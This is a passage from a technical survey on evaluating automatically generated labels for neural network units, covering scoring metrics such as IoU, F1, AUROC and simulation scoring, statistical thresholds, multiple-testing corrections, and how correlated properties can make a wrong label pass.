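Since all the units share one list, a score does well only if its values are comparable between units. Using one acceptance threshold for every unit also requires this. AUPRC values don't seem to be comparable between units. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which don't overlap, the results for AUPRC and most of the other scores were almost 1.00. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader classes, the result for AUPRC fell to 0.11 and for label precision to 0.08, while F1's was 0.88 and correlation's was 0.94. The result for AUPRC probably fell so far because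 AUPRC tends to be higher for common concepts, so a broad class can have a higher AUPRC with the wrong unit than a rare class has with the right one.

The source of the concept vector mattered more than the choice between correlation and F1. When SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, replaced the human annotations, correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.70 and F1 from 0.88 to 0.70.

Adding a constant to every activation can change cosine similarity sharply, a flaw that the averages don't show. In a network trained on birds, adding 1 reduced its result from 0.90 to 0.04. The shift doesn't matter functionally, because the next layer can cancel it out. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the mean first.

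### Strongest activations and random inputs

Marking a concept across a whole probing set takes a lot of work, so many researchers look only at the strongest activations or mix them with random inputs. With the strongest activations alone, they can measure only label precision, which doesn't show whether a label is too broad. Adding random inputs seldom solves this problem.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on 25 inputs from a unit's strongest 0.2% and 25 random ones. If a concept covers a share *b* of all inputs, the extra-labels test adds the label to roughly another share *b*. For a perfectly matching unit, the score can fall only if at least one of the 25 random inputs gets an extra label. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *b*)²⁵, which is 93% if *b* is 10%, 22% if it is 1%, and 2.5% if it is 0.1%. In the simulations, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of runs. Correlation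 on all inputs passes both tests, but with this sampling it fails the extra-labels test, and its ranking result drops from 0.877 to 0.661. Weighting the inputs to undo the oversampling would remove the bias, but with so few random inputs the sampling error would still be large.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of sample to score labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. In its method, *simulation scoring*, GPT-4 writes a short description of the neuron and then uses only that description to predict the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

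Most scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average of 0.15. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In its summary, OpenAI takes such a score to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". OpenAI also warns that even high-scoring descriptions may do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

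Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that maximise the score. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, these directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in that layer. But the 0.718 comes from the same mixture of strong and random examples, so the labels could still be too broad.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If its description is just "the word stop", the simulator will predict activity on every "stop" and can still get a high correlation, because most of the occurrences in the sample come from the strongest activations. The group instead shows a language model whole passages from across the feature's activation range, mixed with 20 random ones that don't activate it, and asks which ones do. This checks weaker activations too. But if one passage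 in a hundred used "stop" in another context, 20 random passages would include such a case only 18% of the time.

Simulation scoring is still used, for example in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) on features of image networks. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) instead reports F1, computed on held-out positive samples and random negatives. F1 passes both tests when computed on a representative probing set, but this mixture can again leave out the cases that would show that a label is too broad.

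### High simulation scores, low F1

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether high simulation scores mean accurate labels. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. To measure the hit rate, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To measure label precision, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. They also checked the sentences by hand and removed ambiguous ones.

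The average hit rate was 0.64 and the average label precision was 0.50, for a mean F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the original labels contained information about their neurons. But many were wrong about individual cases. The neuron for "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but inactive in one about Thursday. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

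Huang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the excerpts used to compute the simulation score, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if an excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. A label with a hit rate of 50% could therefore easily get a perfect simulation score.

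Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a score of 0.95 gives little more assurance than a score of 0.8. The simulation score may still be informative over a wider range, because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are usually weak over such a narrow range. Huang and colleagues also counted a neuron as active at any activation above zero, while the descriptions were meant for strong activations. A higher cut-off might improve label precision, but could only lower the hit rate.

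Training a classifier on the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to a given label raised F1 to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons from the same layer. Information about the concept was evidently available across much of the layer, and neurons with suitable labels had only a small advantage. Huang and colleagues also found little evidence that changing the labelled neurons changed the network's output in the way the labels implied.

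### Units built to respond to a concept

Constructed units can also test the methods that write labels. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions with known behaviour, most of which transform numbers or strings of text. The most neuron-like are 140 functions that respond to a single concept and 60 that respond to either of two. Each of these prompts the language model Vicuna to judge whether a word is associated with the concept. The activation is the probability that Vicuna gives to "associated" rather than "not associated". It averaged 0.85 on words that people had listed for the concept and 0.08 on words listed for other concepts, so the units behave largely as intended.

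Schwettmann and colleagues then had language models describe the functions. When GPT-4 chose its own test words, its success rate on the concept functions was 0.56. It tended to start with everyday words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a unit for arachnids. When it was given ten words instead, two related to the concept and eight unrelated, its success rate was 0.89, and letting it also run its own tests brought no improvement. Across all types of function, the best agent that chose its own inputs failed on 48% of the functions.

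A description counts as successful if a second model can use it to pick the right word out of three, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The two wrong words come from other functions, which makes the test lenient towards broad labels. For instance, GPT-4 described a unit for "road transport" as selective for ground transportation vehicles. This description was too broad, because the unit's activation was 0.98 for "car" and "bus" but 0.13 for "train". It would still let a model pick "bus" from a list that also contained "skiing" and "Athena".

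Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, a similar agent for image networks, in 2024. In the version used by *AnyBottle* (2026), the agent can view the real images that activate a unit most strongly, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's activation on them. MAIA's developers also tested it on synthetic neurons, whose concepts they knew. But they evaluated descriptions with a variant of mean activation difference on generated images, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that mean activation difference fails to reject labels that are too narrow. Running experiments with an agent is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that describing 100 neurons of a ResNet-50 cost about $65, including repeat runs for about ten that got no description the first time.

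### From known units to hidden ones

Correlation passes the two tests regardless of the kind of unit. If a concept has base rate *b* and correlates positively with the unit, deleting half the labels at random multiplies the expected correlation by about √((1 − *b*) / (2 − *b*)), and doubling the labels multiplies it by about √((1 − 2*b*) / (2 − 2*b*)). Both factors are at most 0.71 whatever the unit's activations are, so the result also holds for hidden units.

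IoU and F1 are less dependable. Doubling the labels raises IoU if the unit's false alarm rate exceeds IoU / (1 + IoU). The same condition determined when adding concepts with OR raised a logical formula's score. For example, the Kansas State group's neuron 43 was active on 95.5% of central reservations and 85.0% of other images. At a base rate of 1%, its IoU for "central_reservation" would be 0.011, and adding an equal number of random images to the label would raise it to about 0.021. IoU therefore scores broad labels properly only if the activation cut-off is high enough to make false alarms rare.

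Oikarinen and colleagues included hidden neurons from two networks in the missing-labels and extra-labels tests. Since nobody knew the correct labels for these neurons, they treated the class with the highest IoU as correct. IoU's good results on those neurons are weak evidence for IoU, because the test took its correct labels from IoU in the first place.

The ranking results are harder to extend to hidden neurons, which Oikarinen and colleagues warn may differ systematically from final-layer ones. Training pushes a final-layer neuron to respond to exactly one class, and the name of that class is always among the candidates.

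Performance also fell when units matched their concepts less closely. Correlation had a ranking result of 0.89 on units trained inside a network to detect bird properties, which reached 96.75% accuracy. The result was only 0.47 for a set of directions with 89.76% accuracy on the same properties. Part of this drop may have another cause, because the paper is inconsistent about whether people or SigLIP supplied the concept vectors for the directions. Hidden units probably match named concepts less closely than either group, and OpenAI notes in its summary that some may represent concepts that people have no word for. A low score on a hidden unit can therefore mean that the label is wrong or that no candidate is right, and tests on known units don't show how often each happens.

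## Choosing the minimum score

A good score ranks better labels above worse ones, but researchers still have to choose the minimum score for accepting a label. They can set it by convention, derive it from sampling error, compare it with the score expected by chance, or base it on how much harm a wrong label would do. A label can easily pass under one of these methods and fail under another.

### Conventional thresholds

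Most thresholds are conventions, such as an IoU of 0.04, a hit rate of 80% or a simulation score of 0.8. They are good enough for comparing networks or layers, but not for deciding whether to believe a single label. *Concept-Monitor* (2023), which follows neurons through training, varied its threshold and recounted the neurons that passed. The counts changed, but later layers still had more labelled neurons, with more complex concepts. When the threshold was very high, no neuron passed. According to the paper, its thresholds suit only CLIP-Dissect, and other labelling methods need their own.

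### Sampling error in one score

A hit rate measured on a few images differs from the rate over all possible images of the concept. If the measured rate is *h* and the number of images is *n*, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

*h* ± 1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*) / *n*).

"Cross_walk" passed the Kansas State group's 80% rule with 165 of 186 images, which gives an interval of 0.84 to 0.93. "Teapot, saucepan" passed with 88 of 108, but its interval is 0.74 to 0.89, so its true hit rate could easily be below 0.80.

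A stricter rule would accept a label only if the lower end of the interval reaches the threshold. With 108 images, this takes 94 hits instead of 87. A neuron with a true hit rate of exactly 0.80 passes the ordinary rule about half the time, no matter how many images are used, but passes the stricter rule only about one time in forty.

The formula breaks down for very small samples, such as the ten sentences per label in the text study by Das and colleagues. A direct calculation shows that ten sentences can establish little, because a neuron with a true hit rate of 0.75 would be active on all ten 5.6% of the time. Ruling out a true rate below 0.80 with the same confidence as the stricter rule takes 17 hits out of 17.

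These intervals only account for random variation in which images were sampled. They assume that the images are a random sample of the concept, which image search results are not.

### The best of many scores

A labelling method computes many scores and keeps the highest, which is more likely than the others to be inflated by chance. Suppose a unit is unrelated to all 1,000 candidate concepts. Every true AUROC is then 0.5, but the measured values scatter around it. The table gives the highest of them on a probing set of 10,000 inputs, assuming the candidates are independent of one another.

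| Concept examples per candidate | Average best AUROC | Value that the best exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

An AUROC of 0.75 would be strong evidence for a concept with 200 examples. But with 1,000 concepts of ten examples each, the best AUROC would on average be higher than 0.75 by chance alone.

Yan and colleagues derive a limit on the error that holds for all candidates at once. When the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree, their argument has three steps.

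1. **Limit the error for one candidate.** Accuracy is an average of *n* yes-or-no results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that it is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²).
2. **Share out the permitted risk.** The *union bound* is the rule that the probability of at least one of several mishaps is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are related. To keep the total risk below δ with |*C*| candidates, allow each one a risk of δ / |*C*|.
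3. **Solve for the error.** Setting 2e^(−2*n*ε²) equal to δ / |*C*| gives

ε = √( ln(2|*C*| / δ) / (2*n*) ).

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm is 10.6 and the error is at most 0.023. Adding candidates raises this limit slowly, because their number appears only inside the logarithm. With two million candidates, the size of the Kansas State group's class hierarchy, the limit is 0.030.

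The label with the best measured score may be overrated by up to ε, while the label with the best true score may be underrated by up to ε. The chosen label's true score is therefore at most 2ε below the best true score, or 0.046 in this example.

For AUROC, *n*·*b*(1 − *b*) replaces *n*, where *b* is the base rate. If the concept appears in one input in a thousand, the limit rises from 0.023 to 0.73, because there are only ten concept examples. Even a perfect measured AUROC would then guarantee a true value of only 0.27. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would take about 2.1 million inputs.

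The formulas for IoU, hit rate and label precision are the same as for accuracy, except that *n* counts only the inputs in the denominator. The paper's main table gives *n* as a share of the probing set, but in the formulas *n* must be a count, as in the paper's appendix. The next table applies all five to the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, of which 200 show the concept, 300 activate the unit, and 150 do both. The last column assumes that every candidate has similar counts.

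| Score | Measured value | Effective number of inputs | Error limit, 1 candidate | Error limit, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 350 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Label precision | 0.50 | 300 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Hit rate | 0.75 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.74 to 0.996 | 196 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Yan and colleagues suggest using such results to choose a score, and accuracy also had the smallest errors in their simulations. But a small error is only useful if the scores of right and wrong labels differ by more than the error. In this example, a label that applied to no input would have an accuracy of 0.97, only 0.01 below the real label's, and this difference is smaller than the error limit of 0.023. The empty label's IoU would be 0, compared with 0.43 for the real label, so IoU separates the two easily despite its larger error.

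The limits are also worst cases. With ten concept examples and a true AUROC of 0.9, the standard error cannot exceed √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10) = 0.095. Two standard errors are therefore at most 0.19, less than half the limit of 0.43 for a single candidate. When Yan and colleagues tested final-layer neurons on ImageNet, AUROC did much better than in their synthetic data, probably because these neurons separate their classes well. The 0.73 is a reason to collect more examples, but it should not be read as the typical error.

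A held-out set avoids the problem of many candidates more simply. If researchers choose the label on 5,000 of the inputs and score it once on the other 5,000, they test only one candidate on the second set. The limit for accuracy is then 0.019, slightly better than the 0.023 from using all 10,000 inputs for both purposes. A held-out set is necessary when nobody can count the candidates, because the union bound requires a value for |*C*|. This happens, for example, when a person or a language model made up the label after looking at the strongest activations.

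The held-out set is no longer an independent check if researchers keep testing labels on it until one passes. The Kansas State group tested second and third proposals for some neurons as well as the first, and each further attempt is another chance for a label to pass by luck. Testing many units also increases the number of lucky passes. If 500 units all have labels that fall just short of the threshold, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, about 12 will pass.

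### Sets of labels from resampling

Yan and colleagues also measure how much a label depends on which inputs are in the probing set. CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on whether they used 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 images. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, returns a set of labels instead of one.

1. **Resample.** Draw a new probing set of the same size from the original one, with replacement. Some inputs appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
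2. **Vote.** Run the labelling method on the new set and record the winning label as one vote.
3. **Repeat** until there are 100 votes.
4. **Build the set.** Add labels in order of their votes, and stop when the labels in the set have at least 95 votes between them.

For example, if "python" had 70 votes, "reptile" 20 and "snake" 6, the set would include all three. Someone who only needs to know that the neuron responds to reptiles could accept this set, but someone interested in pythons could not.

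The method takes little compute because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect with about 1,200 candidates, 100 resamples added 30% to the running time. The table gives results for both labelling methods on three networks, with Broden as the probing set.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of votes for the top label, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
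| Average share of votes for the top label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Average number of labels needed for 90% of votes, Network Dissection | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| Average number of labels needed for 90% of votes, CLIP-Dissect | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

For ConvNeXt, Network Dissection's most common label received little more than a quarter of the votes, so a single run provides very little information about a ConvNeXt neuron. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection was more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of the concept in the image. The ConvNeXt results show that this advantage does not hold in general.

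Their coverage theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the desired concept. It assumes that this concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by at least a margin Δ. The labelling method can then pick the wrong label only if some score is off by at least Δ/2. For accuracy, the formula above turns this into a probability of error of at most

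*p* = 2|*C*| e^(−*n*Δ²/2).

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 inputs, *p* is 0.7% for a margin of 0.05 but 67% for a margin of 0.04. For a margin of 0.03, the formula gives a number above 1, which provides no guarantee. The scores of near-synonyms such as "bus" and "coach" will rarely differ by as much as 0.05. Also, nobody can check whether the candidates for a hidden unit include the right concept.

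The theorem's last step combines the 100 votes. If a set with at least 95 votes lacks the desired concept, then at least 95 resamples must have produced a wrong label. If *p* were 5% and the resamples were independent, this would almost never happen. The published formulas do not match this argument. In this case, the one in the main text gives a guarantee of only 44%, and the one at the end of the proof swaps *p* and 1 − *p* and gives a guarantee of almost zero.

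A more basic problem is that the resamples are not independent, because they all come from the same probing set. If the ten bridges in that set happen to be red, the bridges in every resample are red too. The votes measure how much the label depends on individual inputs, so 95 votes out of 100 do not mean the label has a 95% probability of being right.

### Comparison with chance

Bykov and colleagues point out that Network Dissection often reports small IoU scores, which could be due to chance. Their method therefore gives each label a *p*-value, using the equivalence between AUROC and the Mann–Whitney test. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a poor label had *p* = 0.35, while the labels found by their method all had *p* < 0.005.

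These values are for a single label, but the search chose from 1,473 ImageNet classes and broader categories. If all of them were unrelated to the neuron, about seven would still reach *p* < 0.005 by chance. Correcting for the number of candidates can change whether a weak label is significant, but it hardly matters for strong ones. For example, the three-part label for trucks and recreational vehicles had an AUROC of 0.96 on 150 concept examples, about 19 standard errors above 0.5.

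A permutation test works for any score. Researchers keep the activations as they are, shuffle the concept marks among the inputs, and compute the score again. After *K* shuffles, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (*K* + 1).

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that adding one keeps the *p*-value valid for a finite number of shuffles and prevents it from being exactly zero. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for interpreting networks trained on DNA and RNA sequences, uses 100,000 shuffles to test the AUROC of each feature, so the lowest possible *p*-value is about 0.00001. The system runs more shuffles if this minimum is not well below the strictest threshold required.

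There are several ways to correct for many tests.

- **Bonferroni** divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which is the union bound again. With 16,384 features and a total risk of 5%, each *p*-value must be below 0.000003, so even 100,000 shuffles would be too few.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th is at most *kq*/*m*, and accepts the first *k*. The expected share of false results among those accepted is then at most *q*, if the tests are independent or positively related.
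- **Benjamini–Yekutieli** allows any relation between the tests, but divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. For 16,384 features, this makes it about ten times stricter.
- **The best-score method** records the highest score over all features in each shuffle. A real score has to beat 95% of these records.

*SeqMaestro* reports the Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli corrections, and a version of the best-score method based on the smallest *p*-value. It treats Benjamini–Yekutieli as the conservative choice because the features depend strongly on one another. The best-score method accounts for this dependence without a penalty because each shuffle applies to all the features at once.

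In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used the best-score method on about 32,000 features of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. They compared the model's answers to questions such as "what fascinates you?" with its recipes and car repair instructions. In each of 200 shuffles, they recorded the largest difference in any feature's mean activation, which shows how large a difference chance alone can produce among so many features. But introspective answers differ from recipes in many ways, so even a difference in activation well above this level would not show which distinction the feature responds to.

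All permutation tests have this limitation, because shuffling removes every connection between unit and concept. Even a label that is much too broad passes if it has any connection to the unit. The test also becomes easier to pass as the probing set grows. In the table of lucky AUROCs, a label with 1,000 concept examples needs an AUROC of only 0.54 to pass.

With text and proteins, shuffling tokens one by one can also let too many labels pass. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations and similar marks, and shuffling destroys this pattern along with the connection being tested, so the shuffled scores vary too little. Shuffling whole documents or proteins avoids this.

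### Untrained networks

Another chance baseline can be made by keeping the labels and replacing the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In another variant, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each token, so a word had no consistent representation.

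A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features per autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the feature was active. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by AUROC. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers, while those for noise were near chance.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been correct. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. One such feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". These are good labels, but the network has not learned anything that they describe.

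Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, and some features were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, the spread stayed low, and features with more spread tended to have worse descriptions. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained networks, and claim only that average description scores fail to show it.

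The result also depends on the data and the score. The paper mentions earlier work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Simon and Zou's protein features likewise matched no Swiss-Prot concept after the model's weights were shuffled. Any network can pass on words from its input, but a protein's binding sites have to be inferred from the sequence.

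*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. Some versions froze part of the autoencoder at random values, and another kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders.

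The version that stayed close to its starting point is not a fully random baseline. Its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the random ones, so each could still have a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction. That allows a lot of learning, because two random directions in a space with over 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

A minimum score that shuffled labels rarely reach protects against labels with no connection to the unit, which is enough for someone who wants to use a feature as a detector. Someone who wants to describe what a network has learned needs a minimum that untrained networks rarely reach too, so that they don't credit training with something that was already in the input.

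### Setting both minimums together

These minimum scores mean little unless the activation cut-off is also fixed. Suppose 1% of inputs are concept examples, and a unit's activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for non-examples and 3 for concept examples. The unit's AUROC is 0.98 regardless of the cut-off, but its other scores vary greatly with it.

| Activation cut-off | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Label precision | F1 |
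|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 15.9% | 6% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 27% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 79% | 0.61 |
| 3.5 | 31% | 0.02% | 93% | 0.46 |

For this unit, the label meets a minimum hit rate of 80% at the two lower cut-offs, a minimum F1 of 0.5 only at a cut-off of 3, and a minimum label precision of 90% only at 3.5. No cut-off meets all three minimums.

A fixed activation cut-off can make the minimum score unreachable. Network Dissection's cut-off does this for very large concepts, and the same can happen with rare ones. In one simulation, Yan and colleagues count a unit as active on its top 5% of inputs and give the concept a base rate of 0.1%, so IoU cannot exceed 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02, half the minimum that Network Dissection requires.

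The cut-off also affects which label a unit gets. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered it for 100 random units, colour labels became more common and object labels less common. They argue that the larger active area cannot explain this, since it also overlaps more with small concepts, and conclude that units respond to different concepts at different activation levels. This may well be true of some units, but concept size probably matters more than they acknowledge. If the active area grows from 0.5% to 5% of all pixels, the highest possible IoU falls from 1 to 0.1 for a concept covering 0.5% of pixels and rises from 0.1 to 1 for one covering 5%.

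The safest procedure is therefore to choose the label and the cut-off together on one set of inputs, then test that pair, unchanged, on another. Trying several cut-offs adds candidates, but this raises the error limit for accuracy only slightly, from 0.023 to 0.025 with five cut-offs for each of 1,000 concepts.

### The cost of a wrong label

Statistical thresholds limit the role of luck, but how good a label has to be depends on what people will do with it. Suppose someone acts whenever the unit is active, gaining *B* if the concept is present and losing *L* if it is not. With a label precision of *P*, the average result is *PB* − (1 − *P*)*L*, which is positive only if *P* > *L* / (*L* + *B*). If the loss from a false detection is nine times the gain from a correct one, label precision must exceed 0.9.

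The formula for label precision from the hit rate *h*, the false alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b* can then be solved for *f*:

*f* ≤ *hb*(1 − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *b*)).

For a precision of 0.9, a hit rate of 0.8 and a base rate of 0.01, the unit may be active on at most 0.0008 / 0.891, or about 0.09%, of non-examples. The table gives the limit for other cases with the same hit rate.

| Required label precision | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
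|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 0.81% | 0.080% |
| 0.9 | 0.99% | 0.090% | 0.0089% |
| 0.99 | 0.090% | 0.0082% | 0.0008% |

Few of the units with published false alarm rates come near these limits. The Kansas State group's "buffet" neuron, with its cut-off at 60% of the maximum, had false alarm rates of 0.8% on the search images and 1.8% on ADE20K, about 9 and 20 times the limit of 0.09%. To meet the limit in the bell-curve example, the concept examples would have to be centred almost 4 standard deviations above the non-examples instead of 3, and the AUROC would then be 0.997. An AUROC threshold such as 0.9 or 0.95 is far too low for this purpose.

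Showing that a unit meets the limit takes a lot of data. Even if the unit is never active on a non-example, researchers need to test about 3,300 non-examples to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.09%. Twenty generated sentences, or even a few hundred images, are too few.

The calculation can also justify a more lenient threshold. If a person checks every detection before anyone acts on it, a precision of 0.5 may be good enough, which allows nine times as many false alarms as a precision of 0.9 for the same number of hits. If missing a case is more dangerous than a false alarm, the hit rate should have its own minimum.

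### Leaving a unit unlabelled

A threshold is useful only if a unit can fail it, and some adaptive thresholds are almost impossible to fail. In *WWW*, Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024) use CLIP to score how well each concept fits a unit's strongest images, after subtracting the score of the bare phrase "a photo of". They keep every concept that scores above α times the unit's best score. They chose α to maximise F1 on final-layer neurons, whose correct labels are the class names, and the best value was close to 0.95.

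This is a sensible way to decide how many labels a unit should have. But if α is below 1 and the best score is positive, the best concept always passes, however low its score, even when the right concept is missing from the set. The method of Ahn and colleagues selected the exact ImageNet class name in 64.5% of cases when it had 80,000 nouns to choose from, but in 9.1% with the Broden concepts, which lack many of those names. The threshold did not detect that names were missing.

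*Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (2024) describes another adaptive rule, which takes each neuron's best IoU and uses the lowest of these as the threshold for all neurons. One neuron that matches nothing can therefore lower the threshold for the whole layer, and adding neurons can never raise it. The rejection rule of Ji and colleagues is also relative, because it compares each label with the average. All three rules adapt to the scores at hand, so none of them can show that all the scores are poor. That would require adding an absolute minimum, based on shuffled labels or on how much harm errors would do.

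How strict this minimum should be depends on how many units have a correct label among the candidates. Suppose that 10% do, and that the minimum accepts 80% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 units, 80 then receive a correct label and 45 a wrong one, so 36% of the accepted labels are wrong. A stricter minimum that accepts 60% of correct labels and 1% of wrong ones gives 60 correct labels and 9 wrong ones. It loses 20 correct labels and avoids 36 wrong ones, which is almost certainly worthwhile for the chest X-ray model, but in other cases this again depends on how much harm a wrong label does compared with a missing one.

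An unlabelled unit may still matter to the network, and it may respond to something that no candidate describes, such as the vertical rails that Broden has no label for. Researchers can record the unit's best candidate and score without accepting the label. They should also report how many units they left unlabelled, because with any method, they can raise the average score of the accepted labels by accepting fewer.

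## When the label names a correlated property

A unit that responds to one hospital's markings on X-rays could be mislabelled as a detector of lung opacity, and it would score just as well on new images from the same source.

### A unit that passes without detecting the concept

Suppose a probing set has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show a concept. A property S, which is not part of the concept, appears in 90% of the images that show the concept and in 5% of the others. A unit responds only to S.

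| | S present (unit active) | S absent (unit inactive) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is 900 / 1,000 = 0.90, the label precision is 900 / 1,350 = 0.67, and the IoU is 900 / 1,450 = 0.62. F1 is 0.77, and the correlation between unit and concept is 0.75. The label meets Network Dissection's minimum IoU of 0.04, the Kansas State group's 80% rule and a minimum F1 of 0.5.

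A unit that detected the concept itself, but missed 10% of the examples and activated on 5% of the non-examples, would have the same counts. No score computed from the activations and the concept marks can distinguish these two units, because neither list contains S.

More data from the same source would only make the wrong label look more certain. With 100 times as many images, the expected IoU would still be 0.62, while Yan and colleagues' error limit for a single candidate would shrink from 0.036 to 0.004. Neither testing on a held-out set from the same source nor shuffling the labels would reveal that the label is wrong.

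The 10,000 images contain evidence against the label. The unit is inactive on all 100 concept examples without S and active on all 450 non-examples with S. Anyone who had marked S in the images would see this, and if S were a candidate label, the search would choose it, with an IoU of 1. S is not among the candidates, perhaps because nobody thought of it, so the search picks the wrong label.

A search that starts from the concept can choose the wrong unit even if the network has a genuine detector for the concept. If that detector had a hit rate of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 0.06, its IoU would be 0.55, and the search would choose the unit for S, which has a higher IoU.

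The error becomes visible only when the correlation between S and the concept weakens. If S appeared in 5% of all images, whether or not they showed the concept, the hit rate would fall to 0.05 and the IoU to 0.034, below Network Dissection's minimum. If S still appeared in 20% of the concept examples, the IoU would be 0.14 and the label would pass.

### A wrong label or a flawed network

In the X-ray example, suppose that every image of lung opacity in the probing set came from a hospital that stamps a marking on its scans. If the marking and lung opacity were not correlated in the training images, the network had no reason to learn the marking as a sign of pneumonia. The label is wrong, but the network may be sound, and a better probing set would correct the label.

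If the training images had the same pattern, the network may have learned to use the marking as evidence of pneumonia. The label "lung opacity" then hides a flaw, because the predictions will get worse at any hospital that does not use the marking. Researchers call this reliance on a correlated property a *shortcut*.

A wrong label can also suggest a flaw that the network does not have. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates English sentences about doctors into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine article "el". In its training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, but if the neuron responds to men, the model is only expressing the person's gender.

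Sentences like those in the training data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, even if someone labels both properties, because the two always occur together. Lee and colleagues suggest that "the doctor is the man" might activate the neuron, but that sentence fits both readings. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would distinguish them.

### Broader concepts, narrower concepts, cues and artefacts

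A unit can also respond to something closely related to the concept, rather than to a separate property that accompanies it. The next table gives invented figures for five units that might be labelled "crosswalk", again with 1,000 concept examples and 9,000 non-examples.

| What the unit responds to | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Label precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated property: traffic lights | 0.90 | 5% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
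| Broader concept: any road marking | 1.00 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Narrower concept: crosswalks seen from above | 0.40 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Low-level cue: pale parallel stripes | 0.80 | 20% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
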